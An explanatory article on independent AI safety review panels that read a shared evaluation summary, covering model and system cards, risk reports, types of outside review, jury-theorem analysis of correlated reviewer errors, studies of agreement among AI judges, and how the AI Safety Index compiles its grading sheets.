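# Independent AI safety review panels that work from a shared evaluation summary

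## What the panels read and what independence means

An independent AI safety review panel is a group of people from outside an AI company who judge how dangerous one of its systems is, or whether the company's own assessment of the danger is sound. Companies, governments and non-profit groups convene these panels because a developer has a stake in the results of evaluating its own system. Reviewers often start from a document rather than the system itself, since testing a large model takes money, computing power and access that most outsiders lack. The document describes what the system can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards surround it. When every member of a panel receives the same document, it is the panel's shared summary.

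An error or gap in the shared summary reaches every reviewer, so five people who agree after reading it may know little more than one careful reader would. How much more is hard to establish because direct experiments on panels of human reviewers of AI safety appear to be scarce. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other fields that use expert judges, or from AI models acting as reviewers.

### The documents

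*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the oldest of these documents, the model card. Developers would release a card of one or two pages with every trained model, in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Buyers and regulators could then compare models and see failures that a good average score can hide, such as a face classifier's errors on darker-skinned women. The developer writes the card and may withhold information. Mitchell and colleagues did not want it to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that some developers could give only minimal details of their training data. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a filter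 for toxic comments, for which a couple of pages may well be enough.

A panel today is more likely to read a system card than a model card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system card as a description of an AI system's properties and risk profile, where the system includes the software and safeguards around the model. Companies use the two names loosely. The developer writes this document too, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers often omit details of their methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators they used. They also warn that outsiders working from public information can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

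OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose, and the list also serves as a checklist of likely gaps. It includes the system tested, its access to tools, the harness (the software that runs the model through the test), the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. A score means little without these details, because a model that fails a hacking task with no tools and a small budget may pass it with tools and a larger budget.

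In a risk report, the developer presents evidence and also argues for a conclusion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, a risk report has to explain how a model's capabilities, the specific ways it could do harm, and the safeguards against those harms fit together. It also has to give an overall level of risk and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it. A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, is similar. The public version of a risk report has redactions, for instance about training methods and partner organizations.

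These reports can be very long. Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi was moderately reassured by it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." Readers have to presume this even with a long report, because they can check only what it includes.

The last document is a file of evidence compiled by a non-profit, a regulator or the panel's own staff rather than by the developer. It may hold published test results, company policies, news reports and answers to questionnaires. Even when the compiler is independent, some items may come from the developer. The survey responses that the Future of Life Institute (2025) gathered, for example, include OpenAI's own account of which outside bodies tested its o3 model and which versions they received. The file also lacks any evidence the compiler did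 not think to look for and any answers a company declined to give.

### Kinds of outside review

How much a gap in the summary matters depends on what the reviewers do with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) offers a classification by purpose; the Forum is an association of AI developers, so this is the industry's own map. In confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's assessment. In robustness work they test the same safety claims by other methods. In supplementation they lend the developer expertise or extra hands for its internal testing, which is useful but is hardly a review of anyone's claims. Confirmation and robustness divide further:

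| Type of review | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic review (confirmation) | Follows the argument from test results to safety verdict | Claims, evidence, assumptions and decision thresholds in writing | Differences between the system on paper and the system in operation |
| Methodology review (confirmation) | Asks whether the tests measure the danger in question | Test specifications, scoring rules, statistical methods | Faults that appear only when a test runs |
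| Replication (confirmation) | Runs the developer's tests again | A near-identical model, the exact prompts and scoring rules | Design flaws that do not show in the results |
| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Applies methods of the assessor's own choosing | A representative version of the model, sometimes with less safety training | Whatever the assessor's methods do not reach |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to get around the safeguards | A model with its safeguards in place | Attacks that outsiders invent after release |

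Holistic review depends most on the shared summary, because the summary is nearly everything the reviewer examines. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this kind of review of an Anthropic report about sabotage by AI. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other material, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the information was adequate and how rigorous the analysis was.

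The Frontier Model Forum expects a holistic reviewer to catch faults such as circular arguments, the treatment of missing evidence as evidence of safety, and the selective use of favorable data. To notice selective use, a reviewer needs some sign of the data the developer left out, and a well-edited summary may contain none.

A methodology reviewer works from a fuller file but is in much the same position. A biologist can see that a quiz on pathogens measures textbook knowledge and provides little evidence of the ability to build a weapon, and can also notice when an expected test is absent. It is much harder to notice that a result is missing from a test the summary describes, because the remaining results look complete.

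Replication reduces the dependence because the reviewers produce new numbers. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors with months to work who rerun a sample of the internal tests to be able to detect cherry-picked results. The developer still chooses the tests, so if a test measures the wrong thing, rerunning it will repeat the error.

Reviewers who run their own tests rely on the summary least, but they usually still rely on it somewhat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside laboratories early versions of GPT-5 along with selected results from its own evaluations. The Forum suggests giving adversarial testers documentation of known vulnerabilities so that they don't repeat old work. Both practices save time but may steer testers toward what the developer has already thought of.

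### Two meanings of independence

Calling a reviewer independent usually means that it has institutional independence, with no financial, managerial or personal ties to the developer. Brundage and colleagues set out what this would require of AI auditors. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they have. An audit firm should not draw a material share of its revenue from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, which may be too strict for a field with so few clients. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period.

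Reviewers' payment should not depend on their findings. OpenAI says its payments never do, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a friendly report. A company's control over publication also limits independence. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

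Anthropic's policy calls for at least one "disinterested" external reviewer. In April, Anthropic (2026) began allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to request external reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

All these rules bear on motive. Independence of errors is a different property, and it belongs to a group of reviewers rather than to any one of them. It holds when, once the truth is fixed, one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. For reviewers A and B:

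P(A and B both wrong | truth) = P(A wrong | truth) × P(B wrong | truth)

A panel can satisfy every rule about money and careers and still fail this condition badly. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a company network. The model succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts without tools, and in 45 of 100 with standard hacking software and more time. The shared summary includes only the first result, perhaps only because the longer run finished after the document's deadline. The panel consists of a university cryptographer, a retired bank regulator and an engineer from a non-profit. None of them owns shares in the developer, has worked there or takes its money. All three read the summary carefully and conclude that the risk is low.

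All three reviewers are wrong, although none was careless or compromised. The evidence was misleading, so even an ideal reader would have reached the same verdict from the same pages. If the document were complete and each reviewer had an independent one-in-ten chance of overlooking the figure of 45, all three would overlook it about once in a thousand reviews. When the figure is left out, they miss it every time, and so would a fourth reviewer, however strong their credentials.

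A reviewer with ties to the developer can also make errors that overlap less with those of the other reviewers. For example, a former employee who knows that the company always runs the hacking test with tools as well might ask why the summary omits that result. This is a poor reason to relax the rules on conflicts of interest, because institutional ties are themselves a source of shared error. Three reviewers who all hope for another contract have a common reason to err toward leniency. Removing those ties would still leave the errors caused by a gap in the summary.

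Competent reviewers agree when the evidence is clear, so agreement alone is not suspicious. If two reviewers each reach the right yes-or-no verdict 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree in 90.5 percent of cases. Both will be right in 90.25 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95) and both wrong in 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05).

If each reviewer is as accurate as before, but misleading summaries sometimes mislead both at once, so that both are wrong in 4 percent of cases, their rate of agreement rises modestly to 98 percent while their rate of joint error increases sixteenfold. Two fully independent reviewers who are each right 99 percent of the time would also be expected to agree in 98 percent of cases. Someone who sees only how often the verdicts match therefore cannot tell the more accurate pair from the misled pair. To distinguish them, one has to count how often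 both reviewers are wrong, which requires finding out the right answers.

Brundage and colleagues propose measuring audit quality by inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This is a sensible check on whether auditors read consistently, but if a shared summary misled every panel member in the same way, the panel would still score very well.

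### For and against a common document

Comparability is probably the best reason to give every reviewer the same text. If two reviewers read different files and disagree, nobody can tell whether they weigh evidence differently or had different evidence. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), produced by a group of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same so that differences in scores reflect the outputs and not the judging. That advice concerns automated tests, but the same reasoning applies to panels.

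A shared summary is also fairer to the developer. A company that receives a bad verdict can reasonably ask what the reviewers based it on, and a single document makes the answer clear. The company can also correct factual errors before the panel decides. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have such opportunities at defined points, with their responses on record and limits on their influence over the conclusion. The limits are necessary because correcting the summary gives the developer a second chance to shape it.

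Confidentiality is another reason to use a shared summary, since a single document needs only one security check and one set of redactions. The Forum recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and model weights. Some details of biological or cyber threats would also help attackers if they leaked.

Cost is another reason to share a summary. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even their lightest grade of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so three separate audits of one system could cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Sometimes a lack of skill and equipment is as much of an obstacle as money. OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a malicious user retrained it. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments, because few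 organizations outside the major laboratories could have run them.

However, somebody selects what goes into the document, and for a model card, system card or risk report, that is the developer. The Forum itself writes that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions "through different methods". Readers of one summary may be independent parties, but they have not used different methods, which is where much of the added confidence comes from. Brundage and colleagues' highest grade of audit calls for verification by multiple teams with no shared dependencies, though they consider that grade infeasible at present.

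Comparability and fairness require only that every reviewer read a common core of material. Reviewers can receive more, provided that everyone knows who received what. The main obstacles to giving them more are confidentiality and cost, which are greatest for the most dangerous systems, where an omission would also do the most harm. When all the reviewers have read the same text, any disagreement can be attributed to differences between them, but agreement is hard to interpret because it may come from the shared text.

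## Estimating how much several reviewers of one document can add

The usual mathematical argument for asking several people instead of one is a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. It assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern conclusion that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

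The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased toward the right answer. If the coin lands right 74 percent of the time, most of a few tosses can easily be wrong, but over many tosses the share of right ones settles near 74 percent, well above half. With reviewers who are each right that often, a majority of three is right about 83 percent of the time, a majority of seven about 92 percent, and a majority of twenty-one about 99 percent.

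All of this depends on the reviewers' judgments being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can be dependent even when no voter has influenced another. Two jurors who never speak and vote by secret ballot can still err together if the same witness lied to both, if they learned the same faulty method, or even if they sat in the same hot room. One juror's error makes it more likely that something misled everyone, and therefore that the other jurors erred too. For a safety panel, the most obvious common influence is the shared summary.

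In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann separate two claims that people tend to take from Condorcet. They think larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones under realistic assumptions, but they consider the claim that huge groups are infallible wrong in almost every real application.

### When the evidence is the same for everyone

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) work out how Condorcet's jury theorem changes when a group shares one body of evidence. In Condorcet's version, each vote depends directly on the truth, as if every juror had found a separate clue at the crime scene. Real jurors all hear the same witnesses, so in Dietrich and List's model the truth affects the votes only through the shared evidence. They assume only that the votes are independent once that evidence is fixed.

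Suppose an AI system is unsafe. Its properties affect the test results and incidents in the shared summary but don't fully determine them. An ideal reader interprets the summary as well as anyone could but knows nothing beyond it. The evidence leads this reader to conclude correctly that the system is unsafe with probability q, and is misleading with probability 1 − q.

The actual reviewers then read the summary. Each reaches the ideal reader's verdict with probability p, above one half, independently of the others. The truth can affect their verdicts only through the summary.

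Let B be the chance that a majority of the reviewers reads the evidence as the ideal reader would. The majority can be right in two ways. The evidence may point the right way and the majority read it well, or the evidence may be misleading and the majority misread it. Adding the two gives the panel's accuracy:

P = qB + (1 − q)(1 − B)

As the panel grows, B approaches 1 by Condorcet's theorem, so P approaches q. Extra reviewers bring the panel closer to the best possible reading of the document, but even that reading is wrong whenever the document is misleading.

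If q is 0.9 and p is 0.8, one reviewer is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent. For seven reviewers, B is about 0.967, which makes P about 87 percent, and no number of reviewers can raise P above 90 percent. If each of the seven instead had a separate file, with its own independent 90 percent chance of pointing the right way, each reviewer would still be right 74 percent of the time. The majority, however, would be right about 92 percent of the time, and adding enough reviewers with separate files could bring that figure as close to 100 percent as desired.

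| Number of reviewers | Majority correct, one shared document | Majority correct, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| 7 | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| 21 | 89.9% | 99.1% |
| Limit | 90% | 100% |

Sharing a document lowers the accuracy of a panel of three by only 1.5 percentage points. The loss grows with the size of the panel, because a large panel has already removed most of the careless misreadings and has little left to gain. Going from seven reviewers to twenty-one adds 2.6 points when they share a document. If the panel of seven instead got a better document, with q at 0.95, its accuracy would rise by 4.7 points to 92.0 percent, which no number of extra reviewers could achieve with the old document.

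The 0.9 is only an illustration, and q can differ between safe and unsafe systems. Dietrich and List use separate values for guilty and innocent defendants. When a developer writes the summary, q is probably lower for unsafe systems, because the developer has more reason to leave out an alarming result than a reassuring one.

If q falls below one half, extra reviewers make a panel less likely to identify an unsafe system. With q at 0.4 and p still at 0.8, a single reviewer correctly identifies an unsafe system 44 percent of the time, and a majority of seven does so 41 percent of the time. The larger panel is more likely to follow the evidence, which is usually misleading for these systems.

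Earlier theorists had studied dependent votes, mostly by assuming that some jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought. Dietrich and List note that in most of those models, the probability that the majority is right still approaches one as jurors are added, though more slowly, as long as the dependence isn't too strong. Shared evidence lowers the limit that this probability approaches.

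Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough group is almost certain to reach the right majority verdict requires its members to be both competent and independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why these two assumptions do not hold together in realistic cases. Across all the documents a panel might read, reviewers are right more often than not, but their errors are dependent because some documents mislead everyone. Among readers of one particular document, the errors may well be independent, but if that document is misleading, most of its readers will be wrong.

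Some of the model's assumptions favor panels. For example, it assumes that reviewers misread the evidence independently, but people who trained in the same field are likely to misread the same passages. If the model included these shared errors, its estimate for seven readers of one document would probably fall below 87 percent.

In another way, the model is too harsh, because its jurors must vote guilty or not guilty, while a safety reviewer can say that the summary supports neither verdict and ask for the missing test. Reviewers also know things the summary leaves out. For example, a security specialist may have seen similar models break into networks. A panel of reviewers with such additional evidence falls between the two columns of the table. The ceiling applies strictly only to reviewers who must reach a verdict from the document alone.

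### How much a unanimous verdict proves

Someone who commissions a panel sees only the votes and wants to know how likely the system is to be unsafe given those votes. Dietrich and List derive this probability with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose the commissioner starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, and q is 0.9 for safe and unsafe systems alike. One verdict of "safe" lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50 to 26 percent. Three unanimous verdicts on the same document lower it to 11 percent and seven to 10 percent, where it stays however many more reviewers agree. Seven unanimous verdicts on separate evidence would lower it to less than 0.1 percent.

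A commissioner who needs to be 95 percent sure that a system is safe can therefore never reach that level with this document and this starting point. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury of ten million might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The floor depends on the starting point. If the commissioner had begun with a one-in-ten chance that the system was unsafe, unanimity could have lowered it to about 1.2 percent, which may be low enough for some decisions but is surely too high for others.

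Some dissent is normal in a panel of accurate, independent reviewers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel looks divided, meaning that at least two members are on each side. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time have a correct majority in more than 99.999 percent of cases, but they still look divided in about 61 percent.

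In the worked example, seven reviewers are unanimous 12 percent of the time when they have separate evidence and 21 percent of the time when they all read one document. The difference is much larger for unanimous mistakes. When the system is unsafe, all seven miss the danger about once in 12,000 reviews if they have separate evidence, and about once in 48 if they share a document.

A shortage of dissent, which Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit", can be a sign of dependence among reviewers. They warn that easy questions and unequal skill also make dissent rarer, so an analyst has to allow for both before attributing the shortage to dependence. That is hard to do when a panel has reviewed only one or two systems.

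### The effective number of reviewers

A simple formula condenses the dependence into one figure. Suppose that k reviewers each make an error of the same typical size, and that the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's error is no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors always coincide. If s² is the variance of one reviewer's error, the variance of the panel's average error is

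s² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For m reviewers with independent errors the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten members of one household than from interviewing ten strangers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) equivalently defines m as the size of an independent sample that would be as precise as the dependent one. As the number of reviewers k grows, m approaches 1/r, so a panel with an average correlation r of 0.25 can never count for more than four independent reviewers.

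In the worked example, two readers of the same document are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.58. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.74 × 0.74, or 0.5476. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single verdict, 0.74 × 0.26, gives an r of about 0.17. Seven reviewers therefore count as about 3.5 independent reviewers, and an unlimited number would count as about 6.

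This number measures how precise an average is. It doesn't by itself determine how often a majority is right, though people often use it as if it did. Another hypothetical panel never receives a misleading document. Half of its documents are clear, and each reviewer reads them correctly 92 percent of the time. The other half are confusing, and each reviewer reads them correctly only 56 percent of the time. The average accuracy is again 74 percent and the correlation 0.17, so seven reviewers still count as 3.5.

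The two panels have the same effective number, but a majority of seven on this second panel is right about 81 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the panel that sometimes receives misleading documents. Unlike that panel, the second has no ceiling on its accuracy as members are added, because its reviewers are better than chance even on the confusing documents. It would pass 90 percent with about fifty members and keep improving with more.

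*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) measured how much accuracy each of 45 pairs of language models gained from combining the two models' votes. A pair's error correlation only weakly predicted its gain, with a rank correlation between −0.1 and −0.3. Two models with fairly similar errors may still combine well if one tends to be right on the questions where the other is unsure.

For a safety panel, r in the formula should be the correlation between the reviewers' errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* had five models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, and found that the number of yes votes varied about three times as much as it would for independent voters. By the formula, the five models would count as only 1.6 independent voters, but this calculation also treats agreement on right answers as dependence.

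### Measurements on panels of AI judges

Without such measurements for human safety reviewers, the best substitutes come from AI judges, language models that developers widely use to grade other models' answers. These judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of items with known answers, so researchers can count their shared errors directly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven companies as judges. On the main dataset, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. The study used 1,000 items from each of three such datasets, and another 1,000 from a test in which judges choose the better of two answers.

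On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and its best member on 71.8 percent. On the other two language datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In Kohli's simulation, nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes were right about 94 percent of the time.

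The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 percent of them, so someone who treated unanimity as near-proof would have underestimated the chance of error by a factor of several hundred.

Judging sentence pairs is very different from reviewing a risk report, and the judges were older models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each item also contained all the text needed to answer it, so the judges weren't relying on a shared summary that could omit a decisive fact. Much of the correlation must therefore have come from the judges' similarity. A panel of similar AI reviewers that reads one selective document would be affected by both the reviewers' similarity and the document's omissions.

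Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, two judges from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, and two from different companies 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most alike at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven counted as 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the original nine had counted as.

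In *SynthAVE* (2026), Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon found a larger difference. They used 21 judges, made by giving seven models three prompts each, to check whether product listings supported particular claims about the products. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, where a judge can be wrong by a little or by many orders of magnitude.

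| Study | Task | Correlation between more similar judges | Correlation between less similar judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 (same company) | 0.39 (different companies) |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Claims about products | 0.53 (same model, different prompts) | 0.34 (different companies) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 0.91 (same model, repeated) | 0.59 (different models) |

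Asking the same model again or rewording the question adds the least, and using a different model adds more. The benefit of also changing the company varies between studies. For the numerical estimates, two models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than any other two. Thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

The Amazon result also shows why a panel should not be judged by its effective number alone. The 21 judges counted as about 2.6, hardly more than Kohli's nine. Yet the panel was right on 95.2 percent of products, compared with 92.1 percent for its best member, whereas Kohli found almost no gain. The comparison somewhat favors the panel, because an expert checked a product's label only when the panel disagreed with it. For the other 89 percent of products, the "correct" answer was the label the panel had agreed with. Scarinci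 and colleagues did audit 400 of those labels, and an expert overturned 12, all from cases where the panel had not been unanimous.

Other attempts to get independence by combining different models have had mixed results. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, measured how strongly judges tend to vote together on items with the same true label. For toxic comments, this tendency was clearly stronger among models from the same company than among models from different companies. For text summaries, it was slightly weaker between two DeepSeek models than between models from different companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that juries of mixed model families, all working from the same prompt, still did worse than independent voters would have.

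Using more capable models doesn't seem to solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. So did more accurate models, which make fewer mistakes but tend to make the same ones.

A test with newer models supports the same conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took 84 of its most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had judged the same items. These judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0 percent of cases, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. No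 combination of the judges was significantly more accurate than the best of them.

Some of those answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. Of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so the official answer was debatable. Disagreement doesn't explain the rest, and more expensive models from the same three companies repeated the mistakes almost as often.

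Real differences between models reduce shared failure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored pairs of models by how differently they appear to produce their answers. Shared failure, corrected for chance, was about half as high for the most diverse fifth of pairs as for the least diverse fifth. Whether two models come from different companies seems to be a poor guide to how much they differ in this way.

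Human panels are probably less uniform, but the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' older models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If safety reviewers resembled those forecasters, a panel of seven would be equivalent to 2.5 to 4.4 independent reviewers. But forecasters can look up whatever they like, so a panel that works from a single shared summary might well do worse.

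### Which shared errors a larger panel can reduce

Reviewers can be wrong together because of the document, because they resemble one another, or because the case is hard for almost anyone. All three causes raise r, and the formula does not distinguish between them, but adding reviewers affects each one quite differently.

If the document is misleading, adding readers doesn't help. In Dietrich and List's model, it makes a wrong verdict slightly more likely, because the panel is less likely to misread the document and reach the right verdict by luck. Only different evidence helps, such as a better summary, access to the system or separate material for some reviewers. A common format may also affect the panel's judgments. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that sharing only the structure of a scoring rubric restored 62 percent of the total agreement among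 AI judges. Some of that agreement may have been correct, but a panel that fills in the developer's headings will tend to focus on the topics those headings cover.

If a panel's reviewers are too similar, adding members can help, provided they differ from the existing ones. A fourth biosecurity expert from the same laboratory as the first three will probably miss what they missed, but an expert on how terrorists acquire materials might catch it. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three AI judges from different companies were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 89.9 percent for one model given three different prompts, a gain of nearly two points without an additional judge. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that voting rules which treat dependent judges as independent can keep making errors however many judges vote, although statistical corrections exist.

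A case can be hard in two ways. It may be confusing, so that each reviewer does only a little better than chance. Adding reviewers then improves accuracy, but slowly, as with the panel above that needed about fifty members to pass 90 percent. Or it may be deceptive, so that most competent people get it wrong even with good evidence, perhaps because the danger works in an unfamiliar way. A larger panel is then more likely to be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for repeated answers from one AI model: the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common one.

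Hard cases can cause a fair amount of correlation between reviewers even when the reviewers are not similar. Kohli drew ten human labels at a time from the pool for each item, and these were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Because Kohli treated the people as interchangeable, all of this correlation must come from some items being harder than others. The figures may make people look better in comparison with the AI judges, since the correct answers were the majority view of these same people.

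For the AI judges, difficulty explained much less of the correlation between their errors. Kohli sorted the main dataset by how much the human labelers disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept the effect of hard items but removed any other link between the judges, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

However, the size of that remainder depends on what counts as difficulty. An item that people find easy may be hard for every language model, and this method would attribute the resulting errors to the judges' similarity. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the estimated excess similarity between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for expected agreement. An AI safety panel has even more trouble separating difficulty from similarity, because it reviews few systems and may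 not learn for years whether it was right.

A panel can often tell which problem is most pressing. If reviewers disagree about what a passage in the summary means, more readers will probably help. If they agree on what it means but none of them can check whether it is complete, the money is better spent on evidence than on another reader.

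## Preparing the document that every reviewer reads

The people who compile a shared summary probably influence the verdict more than any single reviewer does, because every reviewer depends on their choices. The panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, has published enough of its working papers for outsiders to follow that influence in detail. The panel judges companies rather than one system, but its members also work from a common document.

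Staff at the Institute, a non-profit, chose 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They gathered evidence on each indicator for each company, 333 combinations in all, and arranged it in grading sheets that fill about 85 pages. They stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and sent the sheets to seven outside experts the same day.

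All seven reviewers received the full set of sheets, but each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave every company a letter grade in each of those domains and could weight the indicators as they liked. The staff averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33 (an F).

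### How one error can reach every grader

The staff kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. They focused on practices where they could find meaningful differences between companies, so they left out how much each company invests in protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which companies rarely disclose. A company with weak security for its weights might therefore get the same grades as one with strong security, whoever was on the panel.

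Reviewers can decide how much weight, if any, to give each indicator, but only if the document includes it. One reviewer noticed such a gap and called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm." The domain relies mainly on benchmarks and documented incidents, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that it probably understates the harm.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own system cards, policies, papers and interviews. The staff preferred these to secondary reporting, although journalists supplied some facts that companies had not disclosed. The Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful, and it considers this a significant limitation. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company has poor practices or has good ones but discloses little about them.

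To fill some of the gaps, the staff sent each company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine answered. The four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) scored lowest. Companies that neglect safety may well be less likely to answer surveys. Not answering could also have lowered their grades directly, since reviewers had less to give credit for and answering the survey was itself one of the indicators. Answering did not guarantee a much better grade, since Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored 0.87.

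When a search finds nothing, reviewers can mistake a gap in the search for a failing by the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a sheet from before the summer edition, lists "No information found" for Anthropic's frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It also lists related material, including two reports on misuse of Anthropic's models and a commitment to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections than one of the company's standard levels. The entry may be correct, but it would read the same whether a company had no framework, had an unpublished one, or had published one that the staff missed. In the last case, every grader would be working from the same mistake.

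In the summer edition, reviewers interpreted missing evidence differently. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. This disagreement was useful because the evidence was ambiguous. If the staff had written "no problems" or "no safeguards" in the sheets, the reviewers might have agreed more, but they would have had no additional evidence.

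For the safety frameworks domain, the staff used indicators developed by SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of these frameworks, and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected. The panel did the scoring. If SaferAI overlooked a clause in a company's framework, the panel may have overlooked it too. Agreement between SaferAI's ratings and the Index is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two share much of their evidence.

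For technical safety research, the staff started from AILabWatch, a tracker last updated in September 2025, and added later work and companies it did not cover. Specialists probably gathered this material better than the Institute's staff could have, so borrowing it may reduce the number of errors, though it spreads the remaining ones more widely.

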